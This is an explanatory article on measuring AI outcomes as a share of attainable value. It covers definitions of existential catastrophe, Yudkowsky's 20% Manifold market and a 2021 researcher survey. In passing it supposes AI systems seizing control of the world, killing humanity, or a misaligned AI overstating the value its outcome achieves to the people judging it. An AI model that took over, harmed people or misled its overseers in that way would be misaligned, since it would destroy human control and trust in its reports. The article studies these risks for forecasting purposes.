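# Defining an acceptable AI outcome as a share of attainable value: thresholds in forecasting surveys and prediction markets

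## What it means to measure an AI outcome by its share of attainable value

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence often give a single probability that its arrival goes badly. The meaning of that probability depends on what the forecaster counts as "badly". In many surveys, a bad outcome is one in which no humans survive. In other forecasts, mostly by people who think about the very long run, it is one in which the future has less than some fraction of the value it could have had.

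An outcome can pass a survival test but fail a test based on its share of attainable value, or the reverse. Suppose an AI system takes permanent control of the world, leaves a few million people in comfort on Earth, and uses the rest of the reachable universe to compute digits of pi. Humans survive, but almost all the good that the future could have held is lost. Now suppose instead that over many generations people choose to move their minds into computers, biological humans die out as a result, and their digital descendants live rich lives across thousands of galaxies. A strict survival question would resolve "no", although many people would call the outcome excellent.

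To turn the second test into a forecast one needs a quantity. Let A be the value of the future that actually happens, B the value of the best future that could still be reached (the attainable value), and E the value of an empty universe. The value fraction is then

v = (A − E) / (B − E)

or simply A / B if the empty universe sits at zero. The best attainable future has v = 1 and an empty universe has v = 0. A future in which suffering outweighs everything good has a negative v. A forecaster who picks a threshold t, and calls every outcome at or above it acceptable, is estimating P(v ≥ t).

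A hypothetical forecaster expects a 10% chance of extinction, a 40% chance that humans survive under an AI system that wastes nearly all attainable value, and a 50% chance of a future that achieves most of that value. Those beliefs imply a 90% probability of survival but a P(v ≥ 0.2) of only 50%.

### The zero point, the 100% mark and the threshold

A statement such as "the future keeps 30% of its value" is meaningless until someone defines what counts as 0% and 100%, and how large a share is enough.

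An outcome's share of attainable value depends on which future counts as zero. A ratio needs a zero that is not arbitrary, which is why 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. Suppose an outcome is worth 30 on a scale where an empty universe is worth 0 and the best attainable future is worth 100. Measured from the empty universe, the outcome achieves 30% of attainable value. Measured from a hellish future worth −100, it achieves 130 of 200 points, or 65%. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves uses a slightly different zero, the case in which humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. She defines the value of humanity's future as the difference in value between a given future and that one, so the happiness of aliens whom humans never meet cancels out.

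The two zero points usually give about the same fraction, but the fractions differ for anyone who thinks the animals left on Earth after human extinction would have a lot of positive or negative value. Some moral views also cause problems for any zero point of this kind. Greaves notes that people who give suffering very strong priority over happiness are less likely to think premature extinction is bad at all. If even the best attainable future is barely better than nothing, B − E shrinks towards zero and v is no longer useful.

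The 100% mark needs two ingredients, namely how much a civilization could ever reach and by whose lights the result counts as good.

For reach, writers on the long-term future use the phrase "cosmic endowment": all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever get to and use. It is finite because space is expanding. Starting today and moving at the speed of light forever, a traveller covers a distance found by dividing each small step by the factor a(t), by which space has stretched at time t, and adding the steps up:

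R = ∫ dt / a(t), from today to the infinite future

*A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) puts the farthest distance a ship leaving now could reach at about 16.6 billion light-years, in coordinates that factor out the expansion of the universe. A galaxy 20 billion light-years away on that measure is therefore outside the endowment. Slower ships would reach less, so what counts as 100% of attainable value depends on a guess about technology.

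Waiting also slightly reduces the attainable value, because a civilization loses the distance light could have covered in the meantime. By rough arithmetic, a delay of ten million years removes about 0.2% of the reachable volume, and a delay of a century removes about two parts in a hundred million. A civilization that waits a few centuries while deciding how to build AI safely therefore loses almost none of the reachable volume, though the lost part may contain many stars.

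The value of the endowment depends on ethical views as well as on how much of it can be reached. On a totalist view, where the goodness of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, a happy civilization that never leaves Earth has a v close to zero, because it forgoes nearly all the lives that the endowment could support. Someone who accepts the same physics but thinks that a few good millennia on one planet are about as good as things get would put the same civilization near 1.

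Forecasters need some standard for B, and two ideas recur. The first is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to aim at what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. For example, most people in ancient Rome accepted slavery. If they would have come to reject it given more facts, more time to think and a longer shared history, then their extrapolated volition includes that rejection. Under CEV, the best future is the one people would endorse after such changes, so present opinion polls are at most weak evidence about it.

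Cosmopolitan value is value judged from a standpoint that also counts minds very unlike those of present humans. By this standard, a galaxy full of curious, happy digital beings with no bodies and no human ancestors would be worth a great deal, though it would be worth nothing to someone who cares only about humans. Greaves, who is similarly neutral between species, writes that even a takeover by AI systems that feel nothing, with humanity extinct, need not be an existential catastrophe if those systems go on to create large numbers of beings whose lives go well. The two standards may or may not agree, depending on whether humanity would come to care about such beings after thinking about it for long enough, which nobody knows.

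The word "attainable" is also awkward because, read literally, hardly any future ever becomes unattainable. Greaves points out that even after human extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom back in its place. To keep such futures from affecting the 100% mark, we have to treat them as too improbable to count, which builds a probability cutoff into the definition of B. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, states this cutoff as a percentile in its thresholds of 50% and 90% of the best feasible future, but most other definitions leave it unstated.

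There is the least agreement about the threshold itself, and perhaps the least argument for any particular choice. In Yudkowsky's prediction market, an outcome is okay if it reaches at least 20% of attainable value. Greaves, for a related definition, suggests that a "large fraction" might mean 90%, with 50% also reasonable, and adds that some vagueness is fitting because the concept is vague. Her percentages are losses relative to the value expected beforehand, not relative to the best attainable future. If the expected v today is 0.4, a 50% loss brings it to 0.2 and a 90% loss brings it to 0.04.

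### From "drastically curtail" to "very little remains"

The idea of judging humanity's future by the fraction of its potential value that is achieved predates the current wave of AI forecasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in *Existential Risks* (2002), which defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second condition concerns value rather than survival, and the word "drastically" serves as a threshold without a number.

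Bostrom sorted the possible disasters into four kinds. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions, as when a superintelligent machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculator and kills the person who asked. In "crunches", human life goes on but never develops into the more capable "posthuman" form that he thought possible. In "shrieks" it does, but only within a very narrow band of what would be possible and desirable. "Whimpers" come closest to a value fraction. In these, an advanced civilization drifts, slowly and irrevocably, to a state in which the things we value have disappeared or exist only to a "minuscule degree" of what it could have achieved. Even if nobody dies suddenly, a whimper is a disaster because what happens falls so far short of what could have happened, which means that v is very low.

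Bostrom revised both the definition and the categories in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. The definition now included the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable future development. One new category was flawed realization, in which humanity reaches technological maturity, roughly the most control over nature it could ever have, but realizes only a small fraction of the value it could have achieved. An advanced civilization run by machines that feel nothing might be an example, despite its power.

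He also proposed a rule of thumb, called maxipok, for people who want to do good impartially: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome". As Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* recounts, this means any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule has the same form as P(v ≥ t). It divides futures into two groups and uses only the probability of the better group, so a future that barely escapes catastrophe and a nearly perfect one both count as OK.

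Whether that loses anything important depends on how futures are distributed between the extremes. *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) objects that the rule assumes a dichotomy, with nearly all futures either close to worthless or close to the best. Forethought, which published the argument, illustrates the worry with a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but lock in authoritarian control and lower the value of all later civilization by 5%. If a surviving civilization without that government has a value of 1, the status quo has an expected value of 0.99 and the world government has 0.95. Maxipok favours the world government because it raises the chance of an OK outcome from 99% to 100%. Maximizing P(v ≥ 0.2) gives the same ranking. Setting t at 0.96 reverses it, because the government's future is worth only 0.95. The example shows that a threshold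 hides any gain or loss that stays on one side of it, but the numbers are made up and the loss is deliberately small, so it is no evidence about how common such trades are.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He included cases where the destruction is not quite complete. He didn't set an exact threshold, but he asked readers to understand that after such an event "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*).

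Those two clauses set different thresholds. If a future loses 60% of its potential, the greater part is gone, yet the remaining 40% is not "very little". The first clause might put the line near v = 0.5, and the second near 0.1 or lower. The second reading seems closer to what Ord intended, and the Convergence Analysis essay adopts it, proposing to amend his definition to the destruction of "the vast majority" of potential. The essay would call lesser permanent losses "non-existential trajectory changes", and it warns that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant. A future with v = 0.4 would then be neither an existential catastrophe nor close to a full success, and most of the usual terms in AI risk don't describe such an outcome.

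Ord's examples also show that an existential catastrophe need not resemble a sudden disaster. If humanity's potential greatly exceeds the present state of the world, merely locking in that state is an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child suffers nothing today but may have lost most of what its life could have been. Ord also describes "desired dystopias", futures that people choose but should not have chosen. In one, humans deliberately replace themselves with machines without realizing that the machines cannot feel. A survey respondent asked about catastrophe in the everyday sense would probably not think of any of these.

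### Potential, expected value and realized value

Bostrom and Ord both speak of lost potential, but potential can be lost in part. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) illustrates this with two totalitarian regimes. The first controls the whole Earth, has perfect surveillance and leaves no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. The catastrophe is clearly the start of the regime, not the eruption. The second regime is the same except for a slight chance that humanity escapes. If its arrival is not an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out the sort of event people want to prevent. If it is one, and humanity later escapes and recovers, then the loss was not permanent.

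They solve this by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. Under this definition, entering the second regime is an existential catastrophe whether or not anyone later escapes. If the chance of escape later disappears, that is another existential catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value is lost. An escape is a large gain in expected value, which they call a "eucatastrophe", a word borrowed from Tolkien.

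They also notice that, in Bostrom's version, if the standard of comparison is the most optimistic future within reach, then failing to achieve a great improvement is itself a catastrophe. The same is true of every value fraction, including v. A world that carries on much as it is now, forever, can fall below the threshold without any particular event causing it.

An expected value also differs from a threshold probability and can't be calculated from one alone. Suppose a forecaster says that P(v ≥ 0.2) is 50%, and assume that v is never negative. Her expected v could be as low as 0.1, if v is exactly 0.2 in half of futures and 0 in the rest. It could be almost 0.6, if v is 1 in half of futures and just under 0.2 in the rest.

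Greaves separates three things that a phrase like "losing most of the future's value" can mean. The first is low realized value, where the future turns out to contain little of the value it could have had. The second is a loss of expected value, as in Cotton-Barratt and Ord. The third is a loss of potential, where the best future still possible has become much worse. Her test case, "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", closely resembles the second totalitarian regime. A global dictatorship takes over and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is around a 1% chance that somebody overthrows it.

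Suppose that before the takeover the best possible future has v = 1 and the expected v is 0.5. If the dictatorship lasts, v is about zero. If it falls, which has a 1% chance, humanity's prospects return to what they were. The expected v after the takeover is 1% of 0.5, or 0.005, a loss of 99%. The best possible future still has v = 1, because humanity can still reach it if the dictatorship falls. The table shows how the takeover is judged under each meaning, assuming that humanity does well if the dictatorship falls.

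| Meaning of the loss | Effect of the takeover | If the dictatorship lasts | If it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential (best future still possible) | stays at 1 | not a catastrophe | not a catastrophe |
| Expected value | falls from 0.5 to 0.005 | catastrophe | catastrophe |
| Realized value | unknown until later | catastrophe | not a catastrophe |

Greaves rejects the definition in the first row because it counts this takeover as harmless. She also considers a variant, discussed by Ord, that defines potential as the value one could expect if humanity followed the best possible course of action. She thinks this fails too, because many of the feared scenarios are catastrophes due to humanity not acting well in them. She concludes that once "potential" accounts for how likely the good futures are, it is just expected value. She would rather drop the word from the official definition, though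 she allows that the realized-value reading is a reasonable alternative.

In its basic form, her own condition for an event C to be an existential catastrophe is

E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X])

where X is immediate, painless human extinction and α is the "large fraction", such as 50% or 90%. In words, the event must cost more than a fraction α of what extinction would cost. Her preferred version adds that the loss be permanent.

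The word "given" needs careful reading. Greaves imagines that advanced AI has secretly made a dictatorship permanent, and that people who still hope to overthrow it one day discover this. On an ordinary reading of "given", their discovery sharply lowers the expected value of the future, so it would count as an existential catastrophe. That seems wrong, since the damage was done at the takeover. She therefore reads "given C" causally, asking how things would go if C happened and everything C does not cause stayed the same. Forecasts of v are not causal in this way. P(v ≥ t) may drop from one month to the next because something terrible happened, or only because people learned of something that was already true.

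Of the three meanings, P(v ≥ t) uses realized value, because v describes the future as it turns out. The escape-hatch takeover would still change the forecast probability. On the numbers above, P(v ≥ 0.2) would drop to at most 1% on the day the dictators won. Resolving such a forecast is much harder than making it. Greaves remarks that an observer shortly after a takeover could not know for certain whether it was permanent, and the same holds for an observer shortly after a success. The actual v of our future depends on what happens over billions of years, so anyone who wants to score a forecast about it within a human lifetime has to rely on somebody's judgement of v instead.

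## Yudkowsky's prediction market: an okay outcome keeps at least 20% of attainable value

A prediction market lets people trade bets on a future event, and the price of a bet serves as a rough probability. If a bet that pays 1 when the event happens sells for 0.19, traders as a group put the chance near 19%. On the website Manifold, anyone can open such a market and trade in a play currency called mana (Ṁ). Yudkowsky opened the Manifold market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* in 2023. Its traders bet on why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can, will turn out okay if it does. By 23 February 2026, 593 people had traded in it.

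An outcome is okay, under the market's rules, if it gets "at least 20% of the maximum attainable cosmopolitan value" that a positive Singularity could have reached, and if "existing humans don't suffer death or any other awful fates". A positive Singularity here means that superintelligent AI arrives and things go well, and the rules add that it should go well in the manner of full CEV "done correctly". Writing H for the condition about existing humans, the probability of an okay outcome is

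P(okay) = P(v ≥ 0.2 and H)

which can't be higher than P(v ≥ 0.2) and may be a good deal lower.

### The definition, clause by clause

The 100% mark is a success without mistakes, so a civilization can fall below 20% of it without any AI turning on anyone. Suppose humans keep full control of their AI systems, hold a fair vote, and decide to leave nearly all of the reachable galaxies as wilderness. Everyone is safe and free, but if humanity would have wanted those galaxies full of life after more thought, v is tiny and the outcome isn't okay. However, v may be close to 1 if humanity would still have wanted the wilderness. Somebody applying the definition would need to know what humanity would have wanted after more thought, which the vote doesn't establish.

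The clause about existing humans is a separate test that excludes some futures a cosmopolitan might otherwise welcome. The table shows how some hypothetical outcomes fare. Its last column applies a plain survival test, the kind used in the older market that Yudkowsky adapted.

| Outcome | v ≥ 0.2? | Existing humans unharmed? | Okay? | Do humans survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI kills everyone, then creates happy minds across the galaxies (v = 0.6) | yes | no | no | no |
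| An AI gives everyone alive a long, pleasant life near the Sun and wastes the rest (v near 0) | no | yes | no | yes |
| Everyone is safe, and their descendants make good use of part of the endowment (v = 0.25) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Civilization collapses, billions die, and a later civilization builds AI well (v = 0.5) | yes | no | yes, by a special exception | yes |

The exception in the last row applies to option L, one of the fifteen lettered reasons people can bet on. In L, present civilization crashes before anyone builds powerful AGI, and the civilization that follows is wiser. Yudkowsky specified in the option that this outcome will count as okay "even if many current humans die", so it is exempt from the test about existing humans but must still meet the 20% threshold.

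The exception also shows that it's unclear whom "existing humans" covers. If the phrase meant people alive when AGI arrives, L would hardly need an exception, since the victims of the crash would be long dead by then. If it means people alive today, options A and B would need an exception too, but neither has one. Both involve holding back AI, in A's case until people have found a way to make themselves much smarter, and that could take long enough for many people alive today to die of old age. The most sensible reading is probably that deaths in a catastrophe count and ordinary deaths don't, but the rules don't specify this or how many deaths would be too many.

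The trader AhronMaline argued that L is "certainly wrong" because waiting for a crash and a recovery would lose too much of the light cone, the part of the universe still within reach, to get to 20%. The trader called that threshold "ridiculously, insanely high". The argument looks mistaken because the reachable volume shrinks slowly and, by rough arithmetic, would take around nine billion years to fall to a fifth of its present size. Another trader gave a better reason for doubt, which is that much depends on whether the next civilization can use what the last one left behind.

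Another trader thought that capturing so much value would be the surprising part of an okay outcome, and that alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) was necessary but "by no means the main factor". The trader reasoned that stars, galaxies and bursts of radiation vary enormously in size, so a civilization would have to be lucky to get a fifth of the total. That doesn't follow if the civilization can choose where to go, because it could go to the big galaxies first. How hard it is to reach 20% depends more on what people do with the resources and on how value grows with them, a question that matters a lot for Forethought's higher thresholds.

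### Why 20% is okay and 0.00002% is not

When Yudkowsky announced the market on an online forum, one reader asked why 20% should count as okay but 0.00002% should not, if "okay" is subjective. The reader had in mind a scenario Yudkowsky described in 2001, in which an AI takes the galaxy and gives humanity a small share as a sort of pension for having been its parents. The reader didn't expect this to happen, but thought 0.00002% would feel great.

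It might well. That share is one part in five million. If a few billion galaxies are within reach, it comes to several hundred galaxies, which contain many more stars than anyone alive today could visit.

Another commenter appealed to scale sensitivity, arguing that the two shares feel alike to us because both seem infinite from where we stand. In the commenter's view, people living with the smaller share would feel the difference between having everything and missing out on a million times more. The commenter asked readers to imagine learning that their own life could have been a million times better, and that someone else had decided for them that either version was good enough.

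If value is proportional to resources, the arithmetic supports this reply. Twenty percent is a million times 0.00002%, so moving from the small share to the large one would add about a million times as much value as moving from extinction to the small share. Someone who treats the small share as good enough would then be giving up nearly all the value at stake.

The lottery-ticket objection is that if a man plays Russian roulette while holding a lottery ticket, and he lives but doesn't win the lottery, most people would call that an okay outcome. They would be comparing the result with the death he risked, whereas the scale argument relies on a comparison with the prize. The word "okay" doesn't specify which comparison to make. Another commenter shared the intuition behind the analogy and felt that the gap between extinction and a millionth of the light cone was bigger than the gap between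 a millionth and a fifth. Yet another thought the disagreement came down to whether people judge an outcome by how present humans would feel about their future or by how much welfare the universe ends up with. That commenter would personally be happy with a share that scores terribly on total welfare.

In the sharpest complaint, a commenter doubted that a perfected human civilization across hundreds of galaxies should count as losing, and thought it "fairly disingenuous" to warn that AI is extremely likely to end badly for humans while counting that future as a bad outcome. The complaint has some force, because a listener who hears "90% chance of a bad outcome" will picture mass death rather than hundreds of inhabited galaxies.

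The strength of this objection depends on how a forecaster divides her probability. If she puts 88% on extinction and 2% on small but pleasant futures, counting those futures as okay would lower her headline probability of an outcome that isn't okay from 90% to 88%, so the 90% figure misleads hardly anyone. If she puts 30% on extinction and 60% on small but pleasant futures, the same 90% is badly misleading unless the definition is given with it. Yudkowsky's market prints its definition under the question, but people who repeat a figure based on a similar definition may leave the definition out.

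Yudkowsky answered that the number is "arbitrary and personal". He explicitly tied it to how bad things looked to him: a bit over 20% was about the level at which he would take the deal, and much below that he would keep looking for something better. The threshold is like the lowest offer a seller will accept for a house, which usually depends on the seller's prospects. A more hopeful person with the same moral views might set it at 60%. I think this answers the first reader's question fairly, but only by giving up any claim that something special happens to the value of the future at 20%.

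### The options and their prices

The market has fifteen lettered options, A to O, and a catch-all in which something wonderful happens that no listed option describes well. In three of the options, alignment turns out to be manageable. In J, something simple "just works", such as training a model on human writing and then using people's ratings of its answers to make it unfailingly kind. In C, ordinary alignment work succeeds on the first critical try, within the time the leading developers have. In M, people get AI systems to do the alignment research for them.

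Other options rely on time or better tools. In I, AI progress is gradual enough for people to learn from each step; in B, humanity delays AI and works desperately hard; in A, the world holds AGI back until people can enhance themselves; and in K, someone finds a new kind of AI that is much easier to align. In O, early AI systems make civilization saner and better at coordinating. A few options are stranger, such as E, in which nobody aligns the AI, but its odd motives happen to lead it to fill the universe with cheerful, conscious life and treat existing humans well.

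The table gives prices from two dates, and beside them the prices in a small duplicate market with the same options.

| Option | Main market, 23 Feb 2026 | Main market, 15 Dec 2025 | Duplicate, 16 Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J. Something simple just works | 19% | 18% | 4% |
| I. Progress is gradual | 18% | 5% | 10% |
| Something wonderful, not listed | 16% | 8% | 7% |
| C. Ordinary alignment work succeeds | 9% | 7% | 8% |
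| M. AI does the alignment research | 9% | 6% | 6% |
| B. Delay and enormous effort | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| K. A new, more alignable kind of AI | 6% | 5% | 20% |
| O. Early AI makes civilization saner | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| A. Worldwide halt until humans are enhanced | 3% | 1.3% | 6% |
| L. Collapse, then a wiser civilization | 1.9% | 1% or less | 2% |
| H. Many AIs balance one another | 1.5% | 1% | 3% |
| D. Early AGIs cooperate on alignment | 1.3% | 1% | 6% |
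| E. Strange motives turn out well | 1.3% | 33% | 4% |

Option E stood at 1.5% on Manifold on 24 November 2025, when 582 people had traded. Three weeks later it was at 33%, with 585 traders, and by 23 February 2026 it was back at 1.3%. One or a few people probably bought heavily, and others later pushed the price back down. No discovery about AI motives explains the swing. Comments under the market describe the same thing at other times. One trader noticed that spending Ṁ3 would lift an answer from 0% to 10%, and K once reached 80% because a single user, Krantz, had "strong beliefs about it".

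The only stated difference between the duplicate and the original is that traders can bet against an option in the duplicate. Only 13 people had used it by 16 December 2025, when K was at 20% and J at 4%, almost the reverse of the main market a day earlier. With so few traders, the duplicate is no better a guide than the original. But two markets with the same definition and options should agree more closely than this if their prices reflect careful estimates.

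### Reasons given success, and nothing about the chance of success

All of these prices assume that the outcome is okay. For each reason R, the price estimates

P(R given okay) = P(R and okay) / P(okay)

and the prices of all the options add up to about 100% whether an okay outcome is nearly certain or nearly hopeless. Suppose an optimist puts P(okay) at 90% and a pessimist puts it at 1%. Both can agree that J deserves 19%. For the optimist, that makes the chance of an okay outcome by way of J about 17%. For the pessimist it is about 0.2%.

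The betting works out the same way. On Manifold, when a question's condition fails, the usual practice is to resolve it N/A, which returns every stake. A trader who pays c for a share in R, and who privately believes that P(R given okay) is q, therefore expects a profit of

P(okay) × (q − c)

Whether she should buy depends only on whether q is above c, so her trades can't reveal her view of P(okay). That view does affect how much she expects to gain. If J costs 0.19 and she thinks it is worth 0.29, she expects to make 0.09 per share if she is the optimist and 0.001 if she is the pessimist. People who expect disaster therefore have almost no reason to correct prices they think are wrong, and market prices may underweight their views about what success would require.

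On 23 February 2026, the three options in which alignment proves manageable (J, C and M) added up to 37%. That total is conditional on an okay outcome, so it doesn't estimate the overall chance that alignment is easy. Suppose alignment has a 10% chance of being easy, and the chance of an okay outcome is 80% if it is easy and 5% if it is hard. The overall chance of an okay outcome is then 12.5%, of which 8 percentage points come from cases where alignment is easy. Given an okay outcome, the probability that alignment was easy is therefore 64%, up from 10% at the outset.

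Yudkowsky's market is based on an earlier one by the Manifold user Isaac King, "If we survive general artificial intelligence, what will be the reason?" The new market's description calls it a duplicate with different options, but the condition also changed from survival to the 20% test, which affects the prices. The forecaster from the opening section expects extinction with 10% probability, survival in a wasted universe with 40%, and a good future with 50%. If humans survive in all the wasted universes because the AI likes to keep a few around, she should price that reason at 40 out of 90, or 44%, in King's market and at zero in Yudkowsky's, where wasted universes don't meet the condition.

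King's rule for choosing a winner, which a trader quoted on Manifold, was to pick the option that came closest to explaining "why we didn't all die", or to split the payout if several reasons contributed significantly. A rule like this seems necessary because the options overlap. For example, civilization could slow AI down, use the time to get help from early AI systems, and then find that a simple method works. Yudkowsky has settled one overlap by specifying that if careful alignment work produces the happy universe described in E, another option wins.

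### Fifteen stories about how things could go well

Yudkowsky warned in a note to the list that people tend to assign more probability to a possibility when it is split into many parts and they are asked about each, while the alternative is left whole. Someone might put P(okay) at 10% when asked directly. Shown fifteen separate ways for things to go well, she might give each 3% and arrive at 45% without having learned anything. Yudkowsky added that the option texts are too short to explain why each story is unlikely, and that a reader of fifteen stories has fifteen chances to overestimate a story's plausibility.

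He describes this as the mirror image of what he calls the Multiple Stage Fallacy, in which someone lists many steps that an outcome supposedly requires and multiplies their probabilities. Ten steps at 80% each give about 11%, which may be far too low if some steps aren't needed or if success at one makes the next more likely.

One trader applied the warning to arguments for doom as well, replying that reality is "even more disjunctive" than the list and that those arguments will have just as little effect on it. The reply has some merit, since disaster can also happen in many ways, and a list of fifteen of them would push people's estimates in the other direction.

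The warning concerns P(okay), which the market doesn't price, so the bias distorts the reader's own estimate. But a similar bias can distort the market's prices. One trader expected nearly all the options to stay within a factor of ten of 6%, roughly what each would get if all were equally likely. That starting point depends on how Yudkowsky divided the outcomes into options. Alignment being manageable gets three options and so starts with about 18%. If he had written it as one option and split B into three kinds of delay, it would have started with about 6% and B with about 18%.

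Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, found the options "long, dense, and partly overlapping". He sorted them with tags such as "Brakes hit", for worlds that slow AI down. Another Manifold market, *If Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has an okay outcome*, uses the same 20% definition and lets people bet on each tag separately. Every tag that is true of an okay world pays out, so the prices needn't add up to 100%, and on 9 May 2026 they came to about 410%.

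Because the tags don't require a single winning reason, their prices look different from the main market's. "Brakes hit" was at 52% on that date, while the main-market options that most clearly involve slowing AI down (A, B and O) added up to 14% on 23 February 2026. Both figures can be right, since a slowdown could be part of most successes but the main reason for few of them. The tag market is thin, though, with 25 traders, and its prices are not quite consistent. "Brakes not hit" was at 28%, so the two tags together left a fifth of okay outcomes unaccounted for. The gap was similar on 2 July 2025, when Manifold showed 17 traders and prices of 56% and 28%.

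In another version with the same definition, users wrote the answers themselves. On 12 July 2025, the leading answer on Manifold was "We create a truth economy" at 15%, with a link to a market by Krantz. It was followed by "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz" at 14% and a long sentence about Yudkowsky being wrong in several ways that don't cancel out at 12%. An answer that many alignment researchers would take seriously, that core human values are simple enough for partial alignment to capture, was at 8%. Krantz explained in the main market that the primary purpose of betting there was to convey information to intelligent people with influence over research, and a high price serves that purpose by advertising the answer.

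### Who could settle the question, and who would wait

For a market to pay out, someone must estimate v while most of the future is still to come, and nobody can do that today. The main market is set to close in 2200, when even a civilization expanding very fast would have reached only the nearest stars.

A superintelligent AI might be able to estimate what share of attainable value an outcome keeps, and one reader assumed that Yudkowsky would ask the AI. An aligned AI's answer would probably be the best available, but a misaligned AI may have good reason to overstate the share. People would already have to know whether the AI was trustworthy, which is most of what they wanted to learn from the estimate.

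The market could also be resolved too early. One commenter predicted that people will argue over which option came true before any of them has, because what they have by then will be neither quite AGI nor quite aligned, and that they will wrongly think the dangerous period is over. If the market were resolved while people believed this, it would pay out for a success that hadn't happened yet.

It is also unclear who would judge the outcome. One trader believed Yudkowsky would resolve the main market after AGI arrives. The version with user-submitted answers and the duplicate that allows bets against an option both state that Manifold manages and resolves them.

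Manifold users can also bet on whether Yudkowsky's market will resolve N/A. The probability stood at 29% on 20 September 2024, 12 July 2025 and 16 December 2025. An N/A resolution could follow from a bad outcome that leaves survivors, but also from a decision that the question is too vague or from the website clearing out old markets. Extinction would leave nobody to enter N/A. The 29% figure therefore doesn't imply a 71% chance of an okay outcome.

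One trader objected that the market would predict badly because "you can't collect if you're dead". This is a serious problem for a market on whether humanity survives, since a bet on extinction never pays anyone. It matters less in Yudkowsky's market because everyone's death would cancel every bet, so it doesn't favour one reason over another.

The okay worlds cause more trouble because winners collect mana, Manifold's play money, which is unlikely to be useful in a civilization that commands at least a fifth of all attainable value. They also have to wait a long time. If a trader could earn 2% a year elsewhere, a payment in 2200 would be worth about 3% of the same payment now. Manifold has at times given traders interest-free mana loans against their positions, which makes the wait less of a drawback but doesn't make the final payout more attractive. One user offered to help Krantz sell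 out of K and advised putting the money into "things that resolve sooner".

Traders can still profit before AGI arrives, for example by buying an option at 5% and selling it at 10% a month later. To do that, they have to guess what other traders will think, which is why one trader called the market a "keynesian beauty contest". The phrase comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a newspaper competition in which the prize goes to whoever picks the faces that most other entrants pick. Prices formed this way can stay far from anyone's considered estimate as long as traders don't expect the market to resolve soon.

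Ihor Kendiukhov, who has opened several markets about AI catastrophe, ran into the same difficulty. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* pointed out that traders in many of these markets can't benefit from being right, which makes the markets in effect "mana-weighted polls". That description also fits the 20% market, even though it concerns good outcomes. Its prices reflect the opinions of people who enjoy the question, weighted by how much play money each was willing to tie up.

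Some bets avoid part of the problem by paying the pessimist first, so that he can spend the money before the predicted catastrophe. In 2017 Yudkowsky made such a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks fears of AI ending the world are fanciful. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017).

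Even this bet doesn't imply a single probability, because the break-even point depends on the interest rate. With no interest, the bet is fair to someone who puts the chance of the world ending at 50%. For someone who can earn 3% a year above inflation, the $100 grows to about $147 over thirteen years, and the bet is fair at a probability of about 27%. Paying in advance wouldn't make the 20% test workable either. If everyone is alive in 2030 and an AI is wasting the distant galaxies, a pessimist who had bet against an okay outcome would owe nothing, but would have to prove that v was below 0.2.

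Other markets use outcomes that are easier to check than value. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* has a fixed date and resolves N/A if humanity is extinct. Somebody will still have to judge which cause was decisive, but humanity's survival won't be in dispute. Kendiukhov has also opened markets on whether Yudkowsky will claim to be more than 50%, or more than 90%, sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. A public statement would settle those, but they track only what Yudkowsky says about extinction and don't measure how much of the future's value survives.

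## The 2021 survey that asked whether the future would be worth "drastically less"

A survey about the value of the future avoids some of the trouble with Yudkowsky's market, because nobody has to wait for the outcome or decide who won. But it works only if respondents understand the question in roughly the same way. In May 2021, two years before the market opened, Rob Bensinger asked researchers who worked on long-term AI risk how likely AI was to leave the future worth "drastically less" than it could have been, without specifying how much less. He published the answers as *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021).

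Bensinger sent the survey to about 117 people, and 44 (38%) replied. He wrote directly to the research team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked, and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts passed the survey on to long-term AI researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy (a large funder of AI safety work), the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom ran at Oxford. The total of 117 is partly a guess because the OpenAI contact posted the survey in a channel with 85 people and asked only the relevant ones to answer. No respondent named DeepMind as their employer.

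The survey predates ChatGPT, so its numbers are poor evidence of what researchers believe now. The respondents' comments are more useful because they show how experts interpret a question about lost value that doesn't specify how much loss counts.

### Two questions and their baselines

Both questions asked how likely it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been", but each specified a different cause. In the safety-research question, the cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". In the misalignment question, it was "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

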